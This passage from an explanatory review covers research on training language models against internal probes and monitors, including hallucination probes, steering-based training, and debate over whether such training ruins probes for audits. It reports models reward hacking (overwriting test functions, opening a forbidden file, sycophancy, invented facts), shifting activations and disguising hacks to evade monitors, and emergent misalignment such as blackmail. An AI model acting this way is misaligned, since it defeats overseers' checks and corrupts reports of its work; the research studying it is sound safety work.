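Prasad and colleagues found few other side effects. Without inserted responses, the trained model made as many claims per answer as the original, so it had not simply become vaguer. Its scores on ten standard benchmarks stayed within about one point of the original's, apart from a two-point fall on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. There is a larger uncertainty because Gemini both labelled the training data and graded the results. If it systematically accepts a certain kind of false claim, the error will not show up in either the probes or the final figures. The researchers checked more than 500 examples by hand for such problems.

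### Asking the model to grade itself

The probes use Gemma's activations, so asking Gemma directly might provide the same information. To test this, Prasad and colleagues had the untrained model write 256 responses to each flagged claim. They then chose one response using either the probes or Gemma's own ratings on a scale from 1 to 10.

| | Fixed the error | Correctly retracted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
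| One response, no choice | 4% | 13% | 17% |
| Best of 256 by Gemma's own rating | 6% | 16% | 22% |
| Best of 256 by the probes | 14% | 20% | 34% |

In an earlier version of the project, training Gemma on its own ratings made it hallucinate more. The researchers considered that experiment too expensive to repeat with the final method.

Goodfire's summary of the work, *Features as Rewards*, suggests several reasons why a model might not use such information when it writes. The model may not treat the task as factual recall, since people also ask models for fiction. Earlier training may have rewarded confident, made-up claims that nobody checked. The parts of the model that detect doubtful facts may be poorly connected to the parts that produce the text.

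However, the comparison favours the probes, because they were trained on hundreds of thousands of Gemini's verdicts, while Gemma was given only an instruction. Some of the probes' advantage may therefore come from being trained to match Gemini's standard for a good correction. A text-based judge fine-tuned on the same verdicts would be a fairer comparison, especially since fine-tuning greatly improved the judges in Ye and Benton's experiments.

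### Steering to produce better examples

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model already shows sometimes, so GRPO learns nothing from a question on which every attempt gives in to the user's wrong suggestion. *VSPO* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses steering to vary the attempts.

They first had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite the model's own answers in two opposite styles, such as expert and elementary. The difference in average activations over 200 such pairs gave them a steering direction. During training, the model answers each question several times at different steering strengths, and the reward is

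$$r = r_0 + \alpha\beta,$$

where $r_0$ is the reward for a correct answer, $\beta$ is the steering strength and $\alpha$ sets how much the style matters. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and $\alpha$ is also 1.

| Steering strength | Correct? | Reward | Difference from the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | yes | 0.70 | +0.10 |
| −0.15 | no | −0.15 | −0.75 |
| 0 | yes | 1.00 | +0.40 |
| 0.15 | yes | 1.15 | +0.55 |
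| 0.3 | no | 0.30 | −0.30 |

Training most strongly reinforces the correct answer with mild steering. The most strongly steered answer is wrong, so training makes it less likely. These updates apply to the unsteered model, so it learns to produce the style without steering.

The table shows results for Qwen3-4B on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Claude rated the style from 0 (elementary) to 100 (expert), so the elementary version should score low.

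| | Expert: style | Expert: % correct | Elementary: style | Elementary: % correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 26.3 | 44.0 | 26.3 | 44.0 |
| Fine-tuning on a teacher model's answers | 45.0 | 66.3 | 21.4 | 64.9 |
| GRPO with a style score in the reward | 30.6 | 63.5 | 25.8 | 60.1 |
| GRPO with a style instruction during training | 30.5 | 59.2 | 26.1 | 52.9 |
| VSPO | 64.3 | 75.4 | 12.4 | 73.7 |

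The fourth row directly compares written instructions with internal edits. The prompt asked for the style while the model wrote its training answers, and the instruction was removed for the training update. This barely changed the style, perhaps because such a small model follows these instructions poorly. When asked for expert explanations, it sometimes wrote simpler ones than usual. The instruction worked much better on a mathematics test, where its elementary style score was almost the same as VSPO's (20.1 for the instruction, 19.9 for VSPO), though VSPO's answers were more often correct.

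Zhang and colleagues also tested questions that came with misleading remarks from the user. The original model answered 23.6 per cent correctly, and VSPO raised this to 64.2 per cent, the best result of the methods compared. In a test of brevity, VSPO did slightly better than a simple length penalty, scoring 60.8 per cent with about 2,350 tokens per answer, compared with 59.1 per cent and about 2,620 tokens for the penalty.

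VSPO bases its style reward on how strongly the software steered the answer, without checking the answer itself. This removes the need for a judge, but if the steering direction captures something other than the intended style, training will reward that instead. Zhang and colleagues name this dependence on a good direction as the method's main limitation.

### Penalising what a monitor catches

A trainer can also use a probe to detect reward hacking, then penalise or discard the answers it flags. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) compared probes with text-based judges for this purpose in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They trained Qwen3-4B on three tasks with flawed rewards and ran each set-up ten times, with the training data in a different order each time.

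- In programming, the model could replace the function that tested its code.
- In medical advice, a wrong answer still earned half the reward if it agreed with a patient's mistaken suggestion.
- In short biographies, the reward counted detail double, so inventing facts paid off.

Unlike Goodfire's probes, these read the activations of the model being trained. The researchers consider this the most realistic setup for large training runs, but it allows the model to lower a probe's reading by changing its activations as well as its text.

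In the first programming experiments, the probe was trained on general examples of deception, and the judge, Qwen3 235B, received a task description that did not mention the loophole. A flagged answer lost as much reward as a correct solution earned. With either monitor, the model still learned to hack in most runs.

The monitors' accuracy before training did not reliably predict how well they would work. An undetected hack earned 3.5 points, 3 for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that compiled. If a monitor is right 90 per cent of the time, errs at random and subtracts 3 points for each answer it flags, a hack earns $3.5 - 0.9 \times 3 = 0.8$ points on average. An honest attempt, which succeeded about 35 per cent of the time, earns $0.5 + 0.35 \times 3 - 0.1 \times 3 = 1.25$, which is more. But a real monitor consistently misses certain kinds of hack, and a model that finds one of them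 can collect 3.5 points each time. Simulated monitors with random errors did at least as well as the real ones, even when they were right only 70 per cent of the time.

The models first found hacks that the probe missed, and later also shifted their activations to avoid it. With the judge, they learned to make hacks look legitimate. The share of hacks followed by an explanation of the code rose from 5 per cent without monitoring to 29 per cent with it. Stronger judges were harder to evade. After training with GLM 5.1 as the judge, the model solved 19.4 per cent of new problems honestly, compared with 12.7 per cent with Qwen3 235B, although the two judges had been about equally accurate before training.

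Wong and colleagues also tried discarding flagged answers instead of penalising them. Discarding the answers flagged by the probe stopped the model from learning to shift its activations, but it still learned to cheat from the hacks that the probe missed. Even a monitor with perfect labels failed in four of ten runs. It discarded every successful hack but kept correct solutions that also replaced the test function, so the model still learned to replace it.

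For the other two tasks, the researchers made the monitors more sensitive and replaced some hard problems with easier ones. They also discarded answers flagged by the probe and used a stronger judge. The table shows how much each version changed the rate of reward hacking, in percentage points, compared with no monitoring.

| | First probe | Improved probe | First judge | Improved judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
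| Agreeing with mistaken patients | no reduction | −22.4 | some reduction | −23.2 |
| Inventing biographical facts | no reduction | −9 | no reduction | −86.2 |

On medical advice, the improved probe and the improved judge both reduced hacking to the level of a model trained without the loophole. The probe did so even though, in a test on labelled examples, it flagged 48 per cent of the acceptable answers along with 75 per cent of the sycophantic ones. Discarding so many acceptable answers wastes training data, but it doesn't teach the model to avoid them, as a penalty would.

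On biographies, the judge did far better than the probe, which caught 68 per cent of the bad examples in its test set but only about 30 per cent of the hacks that emerged during training. The judges are much larger models and cost more to run. The researchers set both monitors' thresholds using labelled examples from each task.

Goodfire's probes helped to reduce invented facts, while Wong and colleagues' probes barely did. Goodfire trained its probes on the same kinds of answers they would later score, had them read a frozen copy of the model, and rewarded good corrections. Wong and colleagues used a hallucination dataset from elsewhere and read the model as it changed during training, and their main reward directly encouraged extra detail, true or false. Neither study varied these conditions one at a time, so it is unclear which mattered most. Both used fairly small open-weight models and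 relied on language models to decide which facts were false. Goodfire's researchers suggest targeting sycophancy and wordiness next, and each would need its own labels.

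## Does training on internal readings ruin them for later checks?

If a developer trains the nap assistant against a probe for invented citations, a low reading is no longer good evidence that the assistant has stopped inventing them, because models can learn to evade a detector they are trained against. An auditor who had hoped to use the probe as an independent check then needs another way to test for invented citations.

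### The objection

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, gave the objection its usual name in a 2025 essay, *The Most Forbidden Technique*. He distinguishes a model's final output, the method that produced it, and the technique people use to analyse that method. He argues that developers should train on the output alone, because they rely on the analysis to discover misbehaviour, and training on the analysis teaches the model to defeat it. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (Byrnes, 2026) quotes this argument together with an older remark by Eliezer Yudkowsky: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability."

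On this view, developers should keep internal readings out of training and use them as a test set to find out what the training achieved. A comment on Nanda's *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026) explains why this test is hard to replace. If developers train on outputs, they can still check the chain of thought, and then the activations. If they train on the activations and the bad behaviour disappears, they have no deeper level left to check.

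The argument became heated in February 2026, when Goodfire, the interpretability company behind the hallucination probes in the previous section, published its plans in *Intentionally designing the future of AI*. The company wants to use internal readings to control what a model learns from each training example. *Goodfire and training on interpretability* (2026) calls this the forbidden technique and expects the pressure of training to degrade any tool a developer uses this way. A comment on that post adds that the pressure would move to whatever parts of the model the company did not understand.

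### Why some researchers want to use them anyway

Nanda doesn't know whether training on internal readings would do more good than harm, but he thinks researchers should find out. All training optimises some proxy for good behaviour, and he sees no reason in principle to allow outputs as a proxy but forbid activations. Some requirements are also easier to state in terms of internal states. One example is that the model should not behave well only because it thinks someone is watching.

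He also questions how much would be lost if training ruined internal readings for later checks. When he wrote, he trusted no existing lie detector, and he regarded Anthropic's use of internal readings in its pre-release reports as experimental. Three months later, Anthropic published its natural language autoencoders, which had helped its researchers trace a fault in Claude Opus 4.6 to particular training examples. This somewhat weakens his point, since a tool that can do this is worth protecting.

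Critics replied that Nanda had the burden of proof the wrong way round. One argued that developers will adopt any method that helps unless somebody has already shown that it hides misbehaviour. Nanda answered that outsiders could run such a study fairly easily, and that he would consider it a priority. He also expected little immediate danger, because changing the training systems of a leading company would be "a massive pain". Another commenter disagreed, estimating that adding a probe would take a few days. The discussion also included a comparison with reward models, many of which amount to a probe on a language model's last layer. Companies have trained against reward models for years without obviously ruining other internal tools.

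Goodfire proposes using tools that need little compute, such as sparse autoencoders, to guide training, and keeping those that need more, such as activation oracles, for a thorough audit before release. The company calls this proposal hypothetical and concedes that tools built on the same assumptions about how models represent concepts might fail together. Activation oracles also often give vague or invented answers, so they may not be good for the audit even if training doesn't make them less reliable.

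*The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* (2026), by a researcher at the group Aether, turns this division into a general rule that developers may train on any proxy as long as they keep a validation measure that is not correlated with it. The researcher admits that correlation is hard to establish, since two measures can share a blind spot or get worse together under training. The researcher prefers probes to chain-of-thought monitors as a training signal, partly because a developer can hold back probes fitted to other data or other layers.

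Byrnes agrees with Mowshowitz about language models, calling the straightforward version "almost definitely a very bad idea". He bases an exception on the human brain. People feel distress when they merely believe that a distant friend is suffering, so some part of the brain must turn the content of a belief into a reward. Byrnes suggests that this is fairly stable because the reward changes what people want, while a separate process, driven by prediction, determines what they believe. The reward therefore doesn't directly alter the beliefs being read. In a correction to the post, he concedes that such a reward can still reinforce behaviour that the reading misses. Nobody knows how to separate beliefs from desires in a language model, but reading a frozen copy offers a slightly similar protection, because training cannot change the activations that determine the score.

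*The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems will probably look like “training on interp”* (2026) argues that different training set-ups damage the reading at very different rates. Suppose a model writes 32 answers, half of which are reward hacks, and a probe is right 95 per cent of the time. On average, the probe passes about 15 honest answers and one hack, so reinforcing the answers it passes mostly reinforces honesty. The argument works best early in training. Wong and colleagues' runs showed what can happen when the few hacks the probe misses are all of one kind and earn a high reward.

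A commenter on the essay put the choice between training and testing into a formula. Suppose a training run has a 60 per cent chance of producing a well-behaved model, a 30 per cent chance ($p_c$) of producing a bad one that the internal check would catch, and a 10 per cent chance ($p_u$) of producing a bad one that it would miss. A company that keeps the check as a test, and starts again whenever a model fails it, ends up with a bad model with probability

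$$\frac{p_u}{1-p_c} = \frac{0.10}{0.70} \approx 14\%.$$

If the company trains on the reading instead, some of the 30 per cent become well-behaved and the rest stay bad but pass the check. With these numbers, training on the reading is safer only if it makes more than about 86 per cent of them well-behaved. This assumes that the company really would start again, which is expensive, and that it has no second check. A second check that still worked after training would lower the 86 per cent threshold.

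### The dispute over refitting

A developer who trains a model against a probe can keep the probe fixed or refit it as the model changes. Nanda worries more about refitting. He guesses that after training against a fixed probe, someone could probably fit a new one and recover the check. Refitting every hundred steps would put pressure on the model to become unreadable to probes in general. He calls this unfortunate, because refitting probably makes the training work better.

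One commenter did not see why refitting the probe would add a new danger. The commenter argued that if the model's representation had changed once in a way that a new probe could detect, the next change would probably be of the same kind. Nanda replied that repeated rounds put far more pressure on "the property of being probeable" and would eventually destroy it. In February 2026, neither had experiments to settle the disagreement.

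### Training with nothing but probes

In September, *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (Libon and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways of handling the probe on three models. Mistral 7B, which had no training to refuse, and a version of Llama 3 8B with its refusals removed both readily answered harmful requests. The third, the reasoning model Qwen3-14B, often lied under pressure. The researchers used probes as the only training signal, with no sample answers to imitate and no judge scoring the text.

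1. They fitted a probe to labelled answers. For harmfulness they used 750 harmful and 750 harmless ones.
2. The model wrote new answers, and the probe gave every token a raw score $z$, which was positive if the token looked harmful or dishonest.
3. Training changed the weights to reduce the average of $\max(0,\, 1+z)$ over these tokens, plus a KL penalty for drifting on ordinary requests.
4. The probe stayed frozen or was fitted further to the changed model, and the cycle began again.

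A token with a score of 0.5 adds 1.5 to the loss, and one with a score of −1 or lower adds nothing. Refitting the probe needs no new labels, because the software runs the same labelled answers through the changed model and fits the probe to the new activations.

Step 3 passes gradients through the probe. It calculates how each of the model's weights affects the probe's score through the activations, then adjusts the weights to lower that score. In the previous section's reinforcement learning, a probe's score affected training only by making some answers more likely and others less likely. Passing gradients through the probe is quicker and puts more direct pressure on the reading.

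Frozen probes failed, as their loss fell to zero while the average harmfulness of the answers stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. Fitting the probes further after every update greatly reduced harmfulness in both models, with little drop in scores on tests of knowledge, arithmetic and instruction-following. It also worked better than DPO, a common form of preference training, when examples were scarce, though the two were comparable with 5,000 pairs of answers. The measure of honesty was how often Qwen3-14B avoided contradicting beliefs it had stated earlier. This rose from 47 per cent to 63 per cent with a single linear probe, and to 75 per cent with a set of 16 probes, any one of which could flag a response.

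The retrained models scored low on harmfulness, but at the checkpoints the researchers selected, they explicitly refused at most 1 per cent of harmful requests. They often reinterpreted the request instead. When asked for a bomb-making tutorial, the retrained Llama explained that a "bomb" is a delicious dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Other answers looked compliant but contained nothing usable, and many were garbled, especially Mistral's. The probes gave the models no information about what a good refusal looks like, which a written comment could easily have supplied.

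The honesty results were clearer. When asked to prove that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed, the original Qwen3-14B complied. The retrained model offered to help with a persuasive argument but insisted that the animal was real.

Libon and colleagues fitted new linear probes to the finished models to test whether the concepts were still readable. The table gives the chance that a probe ranked a harmful or dishonest answer above a good one. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

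| | Mistral, harmfulness | Llama, harmfulness | Qwen, dishonesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 88% | 89% | 99% |
| After training against one updated probe | 87% | 90% | 98% |
| After training against 16 updated nonlinear probes | 85% | 87% | 99% |

Fresh probes did about as well on models trained against frozen probes, which supports Nanda's guess that someone could refit a probe after training. They also did about as well on models trained against probes refitted from scratch at every step, apart from a decline in some later layers. This counts against his greater worry, at least for runs this short. Training lasted 50 updates for harmfulness and 30 for honesty, and a large commercial run applies much more training pressure.

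The figure for dishonesty covers only new examples of the kind on which the researchers fitted the probe. On the pressure test where they measured the gain in honesty, a fresh probe ranked answers correctly only 73 per cent of the time before training and 69 to 72 per cent afterwards. Training did little damage there, but the probe was already a weak check.

### Penalising what a model shows and what it relies on

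Two months later, *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a study from Goodfire, distinguished two things a developer might want. One is that a model should not express a concept. For example, it should not write harmful instructions. The other is that it should not rely on a concept. A model that screens job applications may register an applicant's gender, but its decision should be the same if only the gender were different. Sometimes a model has to rely on a concept without expressing it. For example, it has to recognise harm in order to refuse a harmful request.

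An expression penalty subtracts a concept's reading from the reward, much as the probe penalties in the previous section did. A reliance penalty needs access to how the model computes its decision. If $s$ is the score behind a decision and $\mathbf{v}$ the concept direction, the simplest version minimises

$$\text{task loss} + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\big[(\nabla s \cdot \mathbf{v})^2\big],$$

where $\nabla s \cdot \mathbf{v}$ measures how fast the score changes when the activation moves along the concept direction, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

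Fel and colleagues first tried this on pictures of birds. The model had to separate waterbirds from landbirds, but in training every waterbird appeared over water and every landbird over land, so it could succeed by looking only at the background. To see what the penalty does, suppose the model reduces each picture to two numbers, one for the bird's shape and one for the background. Each number is +1 for water and −1 for land.

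| Decision score | Sensitivity to background | Penalty | Waterbird over water | Waterbird over land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| shape + 2 × background | 2 | $4\lambda$ | +3 | −1 (wrong) |
| 3 × shape | 0 | 0 | +3 | +3 |

On the training pictures the two rules give identical scores, so ordinary training has no reason to choose the second. The penalty supplies one.

The researchers obtained the background direction from 64 birds, each pasted onto both kinds of background, without using labels for the type of bird. They judged each model by its accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. Ordinary training gave 51.6 per cent. The reliance penalties raised this to between 93 and 97.7 per cent when they were applied at the last layer and the whole model could change.

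The original background probe still worked almost perfectly under some of the penalties, but under those that gave the highest accuracy, its performance fell towards chance, as did that of a newly fitted nonlinear probe. The researchers conclude that these models no longer represented the background at that layer. A probe that stops working is therefore not always a sign of a concealed problem, though an auditor can't tell from the failure alone whether there is one. Applying the penalties at a middle layer gave somewhat lower accuracy, between 85.9 and 93.8 per cent, but the original probe still worked almost perfectly.

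In a simpler version of the test, where only the final decision stage could change, the choice of direction mattered more than the exact penalty. The difference-of-means direction gave about 90 per cent and the direction from a trained probe's weights gave about 80 per cent. The two directions ranked the same way in steering.

To study sycophancy, Fel and colleagues used the open model OLMo 3, which became more sycophantic during preference training. They asked it factual questions, insisted that its answers were wrong, and counted how often it gave in. Written comments on the training data would not have helped much, because a language model judged fewer than 1 per cent of the training pairs to contain sycophancy, and found more of it in rejected answers than in preferred ones. Removing suspicious pairs or penalising individual answers achieved little more than training more gently would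 have.

One of the reliance penalties kept sycophancy near its level before preference training and preserved nearly all the gains in ability. It worked on models with 7, 13 and 32 billion weights. The original sycophancy probe still ranked answers correctly 93 per cent of the time, down from 98, and a refitted linear probe ranked them correctly every time throughout training.

### Five levels of checking

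"The concept is still monitorable" can mean several things, depending on what the auditor is allowed to change, so Fel and colleagues define five levels.

| Level | What the auditor uses after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | The original probe, unchanged |
| 2 | A linear probe refitted at the same layer |
| 3 | A nonlinear probe fitted at the same layer |
| 4 | A probe at a different layer of the same model |
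| 5 | A separate model that examines the input or output |

A nonlinear probe can combine the numbers in an activation in more complicated ways than adding them up with fixed weights. Success at level 5 does not show that anyone can still read the concept inside the trained model. Level 1 is the most convenient for a company that has already built a probe into its product, because the company would have no new work to do. Levels 2 to 4 require someone to suspect that the old probe has failed and to keep labelled examples to fit a new one.

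The reward-hacking runs show why the first two levels need separate tests. Fel and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-9B an arithmetic game in which it had to combine numbers to reach a target. The prompt gave only a range for the target. The exact number was in a file that the model was told not to open. The target was always the lowest number in the range, so a model could also do well by noticing the pattern.

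Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the share of attempts that opened the forbidden file rose from about 15 to 100 per cent within ten updates. Subtracting an internal score for forbidden actions from the reward almost eliminated this, and by the end the models solved 96 to 98 per cent of the puzzles honestly. Some runs took the score from the model being trained, with or without gradients passing through the score, and others took it from a larger frozen model given the same text. All of these methods changed the behaviour. On an equal mix of forbidden and permitted actions, the original probe's accuracy fell from 98 to 57 per cent if gradients had passed through the score, when guessing would give 50 per cent. Without those gradients, it stayed between 87 and 90 per cent. Refitting a linear probe brought accuracy back to 97 or 98 per cent in every case, so even when gradients had passed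 through the score, only the level 1 check with the original probe failed, and the level 2 check with a refitted probe still worked.

The improvement carried over to chess puzzles that were not used in training and had their own forbidden file. The untrained model opened that file in 30 per cent of attempts, and a model given ordinary training on the arithmetic game opened it in 99 per cent. The models trained with an internal score opened it in at most 0.4 per cent. They solved between 48 and 71 per cent of the puzzles honestly, compared with 26 per cent for the untrained model. The best result came from training with the frozen reader.

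These runs went better than those of Wong and colleagues, in which models learned to hack despite a probe that received no gradients. One likely reason is that the arithmetic game offered an easy, honest way to earn full reward, whereas Wong and colleagues' model could solve only about a third of its programming problems honestly. Nanda had predicted something similar: an intervention only has to make the unwanted behaviour slightly less attractive if the intended behaviour is also a good way to earn reward, but it has to withstand the full pressure of training if breaking it is the only way to succeed.

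### Frozen probes and frozen copies

The two studies got different results from freezing, but they froze different things. Libon and colleagues found frozen probes nearly useless for harmfulness. In those runs, only the probe stayed fixed. It read the model that was being trained, and gradients passed through it. Fel and colleagues got their lowest harmfulness scores with a fully frozen reader. They froze a copy of the whole starting model, had it read the new answers, and used its readings only as a reward. The model in training could therefore improve its score only by writing different text, as in Prasad and colleagues' work on hallucinations.

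Fel and colleagues repeated Libon and colleagues' harmfulness experiment to compare the methods. The table shows their results for Mistral 7B. For each method, they considered only checkpoints that kept 95 per cent of the model's general ability and answered at least 80 per cent of a set of safe questions that sound dangerous. They then chose the one with the least harmful answers. The third column uses further questions of this kind, which they did not use to choose checkpoints.

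| | Harmfulness (0 to 1) | New safe questions answered | Original probe ranks correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.70 | 91% | 87% |
| Preference training | 0.25 | 91% | 86% |
| Updated probe with gradients, as in Libon and colleagues | 0.16 | 91% | 64% |
| Reward read from the changing model, no gradients | 0.01 | 72% | 84% |
| Reward read from a frozen copy | 0.01 | 67% | 84% |

The frozen copy reduced harmfulness almost to zero and did little damage to the original probe. But the model also refused a third of the new safe questions, up from 9 per cent, which is a lot for a general assistant. The effect was smaller on Llama, which answered 81 per cent of these questions, down from 89. Libon and colleagues' method removed less of the harmfulness but kept the model helpful.

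The last two rows are close, so the main difference to the original probe came from passing gradients rather than from freezing the copy. Under the method with gradients, the original probe's ranking fell to between 58 and 64 per cent within 50 updates, whether or not the researchers refitted the probe used in training. A newly fitted probe still reached 84 to 86 per cent. The researchers also added a penalty to a set-up that read a frozen copy, passing gradients through the original probe on the changing model. This lowered the original probe's ranking from 82 to 67 per cent on Mistral and from 84 to 74 per cent on Llama.

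When gradients pass through a probe, refitting it helps training change the model's behaviour but doesn't preserve the original probe for later checks. Keeping gradients out of the reading largely preserves it. These comparisons rest on one run per setting, so small differences mean little, but the original probe got worse with gradients in both models and in the arithmetic game.

Longer training sharpened the contrast. After 400 updates with gradients on Mistral, the original probe ranked harmful answers above safe ones only 30 per cent of the time, worse than guessing. Refitted linear probes still reached 83 to 87 per cent, and nonlinear ones added only 2 to 4 points. But in extended runs with the frozen copy, the model's answers turned into long moralising passages or repeated refusals, which scored well but were unhelpful. This over-optimisation is visible in the text, so an auditor would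 catch it by reading the answers, without any probe.

### When a refitted linear probe is not enough

In nearly all the language-model runs, level 2 was sufficient. The clearest exception Fel and colleagues found was in a small artificial network, built so that they could follow everything in it. They repeatedly removed the direction that carried an unwanted feature, let training continue, and found the direction again. When they did this every 20 steps or less often, a linear probe could still read the feature well. When they did it every 10 steps or more often, the network kept using the feature, but a linear probe recovered almost none of it, while a nonlinear probe read it almost perfectly. Linear probes also failed at a middle layer of the bird model with one method that deletes a concept during training. A nonlinear probe worked at that layer, and linear probes worked again within two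 layers.

So Nanda's concern about frequent refitting has some support, although the network was tiny and the researchers were deleting a direction, not penalising a probe's reading. Libon and colleagues refitted their probes at every step for a few dozen updates and saw no such loss in much larger models. An auditor who knows that a developer refitted frequently would be wise to start with a nonlinear probe and try several layers.

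Most of these checks also leave open whether a probe would fire if the trained model misbehaved in a new way of its own, which is what an auditor needs to know. They show only that the model still distinguishes good from bad in text that others wrote. In the arithmetic game, Fel and colleagues ran old attempts by the untrained model through the trained one and tested whether probes could pick out the forbidden actions. For harmfulness, both groups relied mainly on labelled answers from an existing collection. Testing probes on a trained model's own misbehaviour is harder after successful training, because trained models then produce few examples of misbehaviour.

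The largest model either group trained had 32 billion weights, far fewer than the leading commercial models, and Fel and colleagues leave open whether their mostly favourable results would hold in longer runs on stronger systems. A developer who wanted to try this kind of training could avoid passing gradients through the reading, set aside labelled examples before starting, and refit probes at intervals as a test, without feeding their scores back into training.

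## Can instructions or internal edits control which lesson a model takes from its training data?

Penalising a reading helps when a trainer can say which answers are bad, but sometimes the same answer has both good and bad traits. Suppose a company fine-tunes the nap assistant on 5,000 answers by a sleep expert who explains things clearly but flatters every questioner. The company wants only the clear explanations, but fine-tuning makes all the tokens in those answers more likely, including the flattering ones. Removing the flattering answers would leave almost nothing to train on.

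### When a narrow lesson spreads

An unwanted lesson can also spread well beyond its subject. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code without warning the user, and the models then gave harmful or deceptive answers to unrelated questions. When training on one narrow kind of bad conduct leads to bad conduct in general, it is called emergent misalignment. Other researchers have since produced it by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or tips for dangerous sports.

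Reinforcement learning can cause it too. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, gave Llama-3.3-70B 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, so the model could earn its reward only by cheating. In runs where it learned to cheat, its misconduct also increased on more general tests, which included chances to blackmail someone and to frame a colleague. There was no increase in runs where it never learned to cheat.

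Ordinary training settings do little to contain the spread. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models on unsafe advice about one subject and measured how often they gave unsafe advice about others. For each pair of subjects, the results from different models, learning rates and lengths of training fell close to one line:

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{other}}) \approx a + b\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{trained}}).$$

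Here $p$ is the rate of unsafe answers, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a rate into a position on the bell curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes 1. If $a$ is −0.5 and $b$ is 0.6, a model that gives unsafe medical advice 84 per cent of the time gives unsafe advice on home repairs 54 per cent of the time. Gentler training might lower these rates to 50 and 31 per cent, but only because the model has learned less overall from its data.

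Training only a few layers did change the slope. From medicine to home repairs, $b$ was 0.63 when Mukherjee and colleagues trained the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained the last three. But sycophancy spread to new subjects almost completely whichever layers they trained.

### Cancelling one factor

Several methods try to separate the lessons by supplying the unwanted trait from outside while the model trains. If an instruction already makes the nap assistant flatter people, the model already predicts the flattery in the expert's answers, and its weights have to change only to fit the rest. The trainer removes the instruction after training.

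Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, a study from Goodfire, express this idea in a formula. The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, as in the discussion of over-optimisation. If the reward $r$ is a sum of contributions from separate concepts, the multiplier splits into one factor for each:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\; \pi_{\text{old}}(y)\; c_1(y)^{1/\beta}\; c_2(y)^{1/\beta} \cdots,$$

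where $c_1(y)$, $c_2(y)$ and so on are the scores that a classifier for each concept would give answer $y$, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the data make an answer nine times as likely, relative to others, if it cites sources, and four times as likely if it flatters the user.

| Answer | Before training | After ordinary training | With the flattery factor cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|
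| Neither | 60% | 12.5% | 20% |
| Sources only | 20% | 37.5% | 60% |
| Flattery only | 15% | 12.5% | 5% |
| Both | 5% | 37.5% | 15% |
| *All answers with sources* | 25% | 75% | 75% |
| *All answers with flattery* | 20% | 50% | 20% |

A trainer can cancel the factor of four in several places.

- **In the reward.** The trainer subtracts a flattery score, which can come from a probe: $r' = r - \lambda s$. With the right $\lambda$, this divides the four back out.
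- **In the prompt.** An instruction to flatter raises flattery from 20 to 50 per cent before training starts. The model's answers then contain as much flattery as the data call for, so training has to supply only the factor of nine for sources. Without the instruction, flattery falls back to 20 per cent.
- **In the activations.** Steering towards flattery during training does the same job as the instruction.
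- **In the data.** The trainer removes the examples, or the individual words, that reward flattery, so the factor never arises.

Preference training allows a similar correction. Let $\Delta_\theta$ be how far training has raised the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, and $\Delta A$ how much more the instruction or edit favours the preferred answer. Training minimises

$$-\log \sigma(\beta \Delta_\theta + \lambda \Delta A),$$

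and each pair of answers pushes on the weights in proportion to $1 - \sigma(\beta \Delta_\theta + \lambda \Delta A)$. At the start $\Delta_\theta$ is zero, so an uncorrected pair pushes with a strength of 0.5. If flattery accounts for much of the preference, say $\lambda \Delta A = 2$, the strength drops to 0.12. A pair in which people preferred the less flattering answer would push harder than before.

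The formula makes two assumptions that often fail in practice. It treats the concepts as independent, so that removing flattery changes nothing else. For prompting and steering, it also assumes that what the model learns with an instruction or edit in place carries over when the trainer removes that instruction or edit.

### An instruction, a direction and a deletion

Inoculation prompting uses an instruction. Two groups, led by Tan and by Wichers, introduced it in 2025.

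1. The trainer writes an instruction that asks for the unwanted trait, such as "You give dangerous extreme sports advice."
2. The software puts this instruction in the system prompt of every training example that shows the trait.
3. The model trains on the examples as usual.
4. The trainer removes the instruction, and users get the model with an ordinary system prompt.

Preventative steering uses an edit to the model's internal states instead of an instruction. Chen and colleagues introduced it together with persona vectors. The trainer extracts a vector for the unwanted trait, as for ordinary steering, and adds a multiple of it at one layer whenever the model processes a training example. The weights adjust with the edit in place, and the trainer removes the edit after training. If the trait is flattery, the trainer steers toward flattery during training. Steering away from it would make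 the weights change even more to reproduce the flattery in the data, and the finished model, without the edit, would flatter more.

Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues published the same year, deletes the concept during training instead of supplying it.

1. The trainer fine-tunes a copy of the model on the data and records how its activations differ from the original's.
2. A statistical method finds the main directions of this difference. The trainer can also use sparse autoencoder features.
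3. A person or a language model reads the passages where each direction is strongest and picks out those that stand for the unwanted concept.
4. The original model trains on the same data while the software removes these directions from its activations:

$$\mathbf{h} \leftarrow \mathbf{h} - QQ^\top \mathbf{h}.$$

5. The trainer stops the removal when training ends.

The columns of $Q$ are the chosen directions, each of length one and at right angles to the others. If an activation is (3, 4) and the unwanted direction is (0, 1), the model continues with (3, 0). Gradients also pass through the deletion, so training has to fit the data without using the deleted directions.

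### Goblins, emojis and refusals

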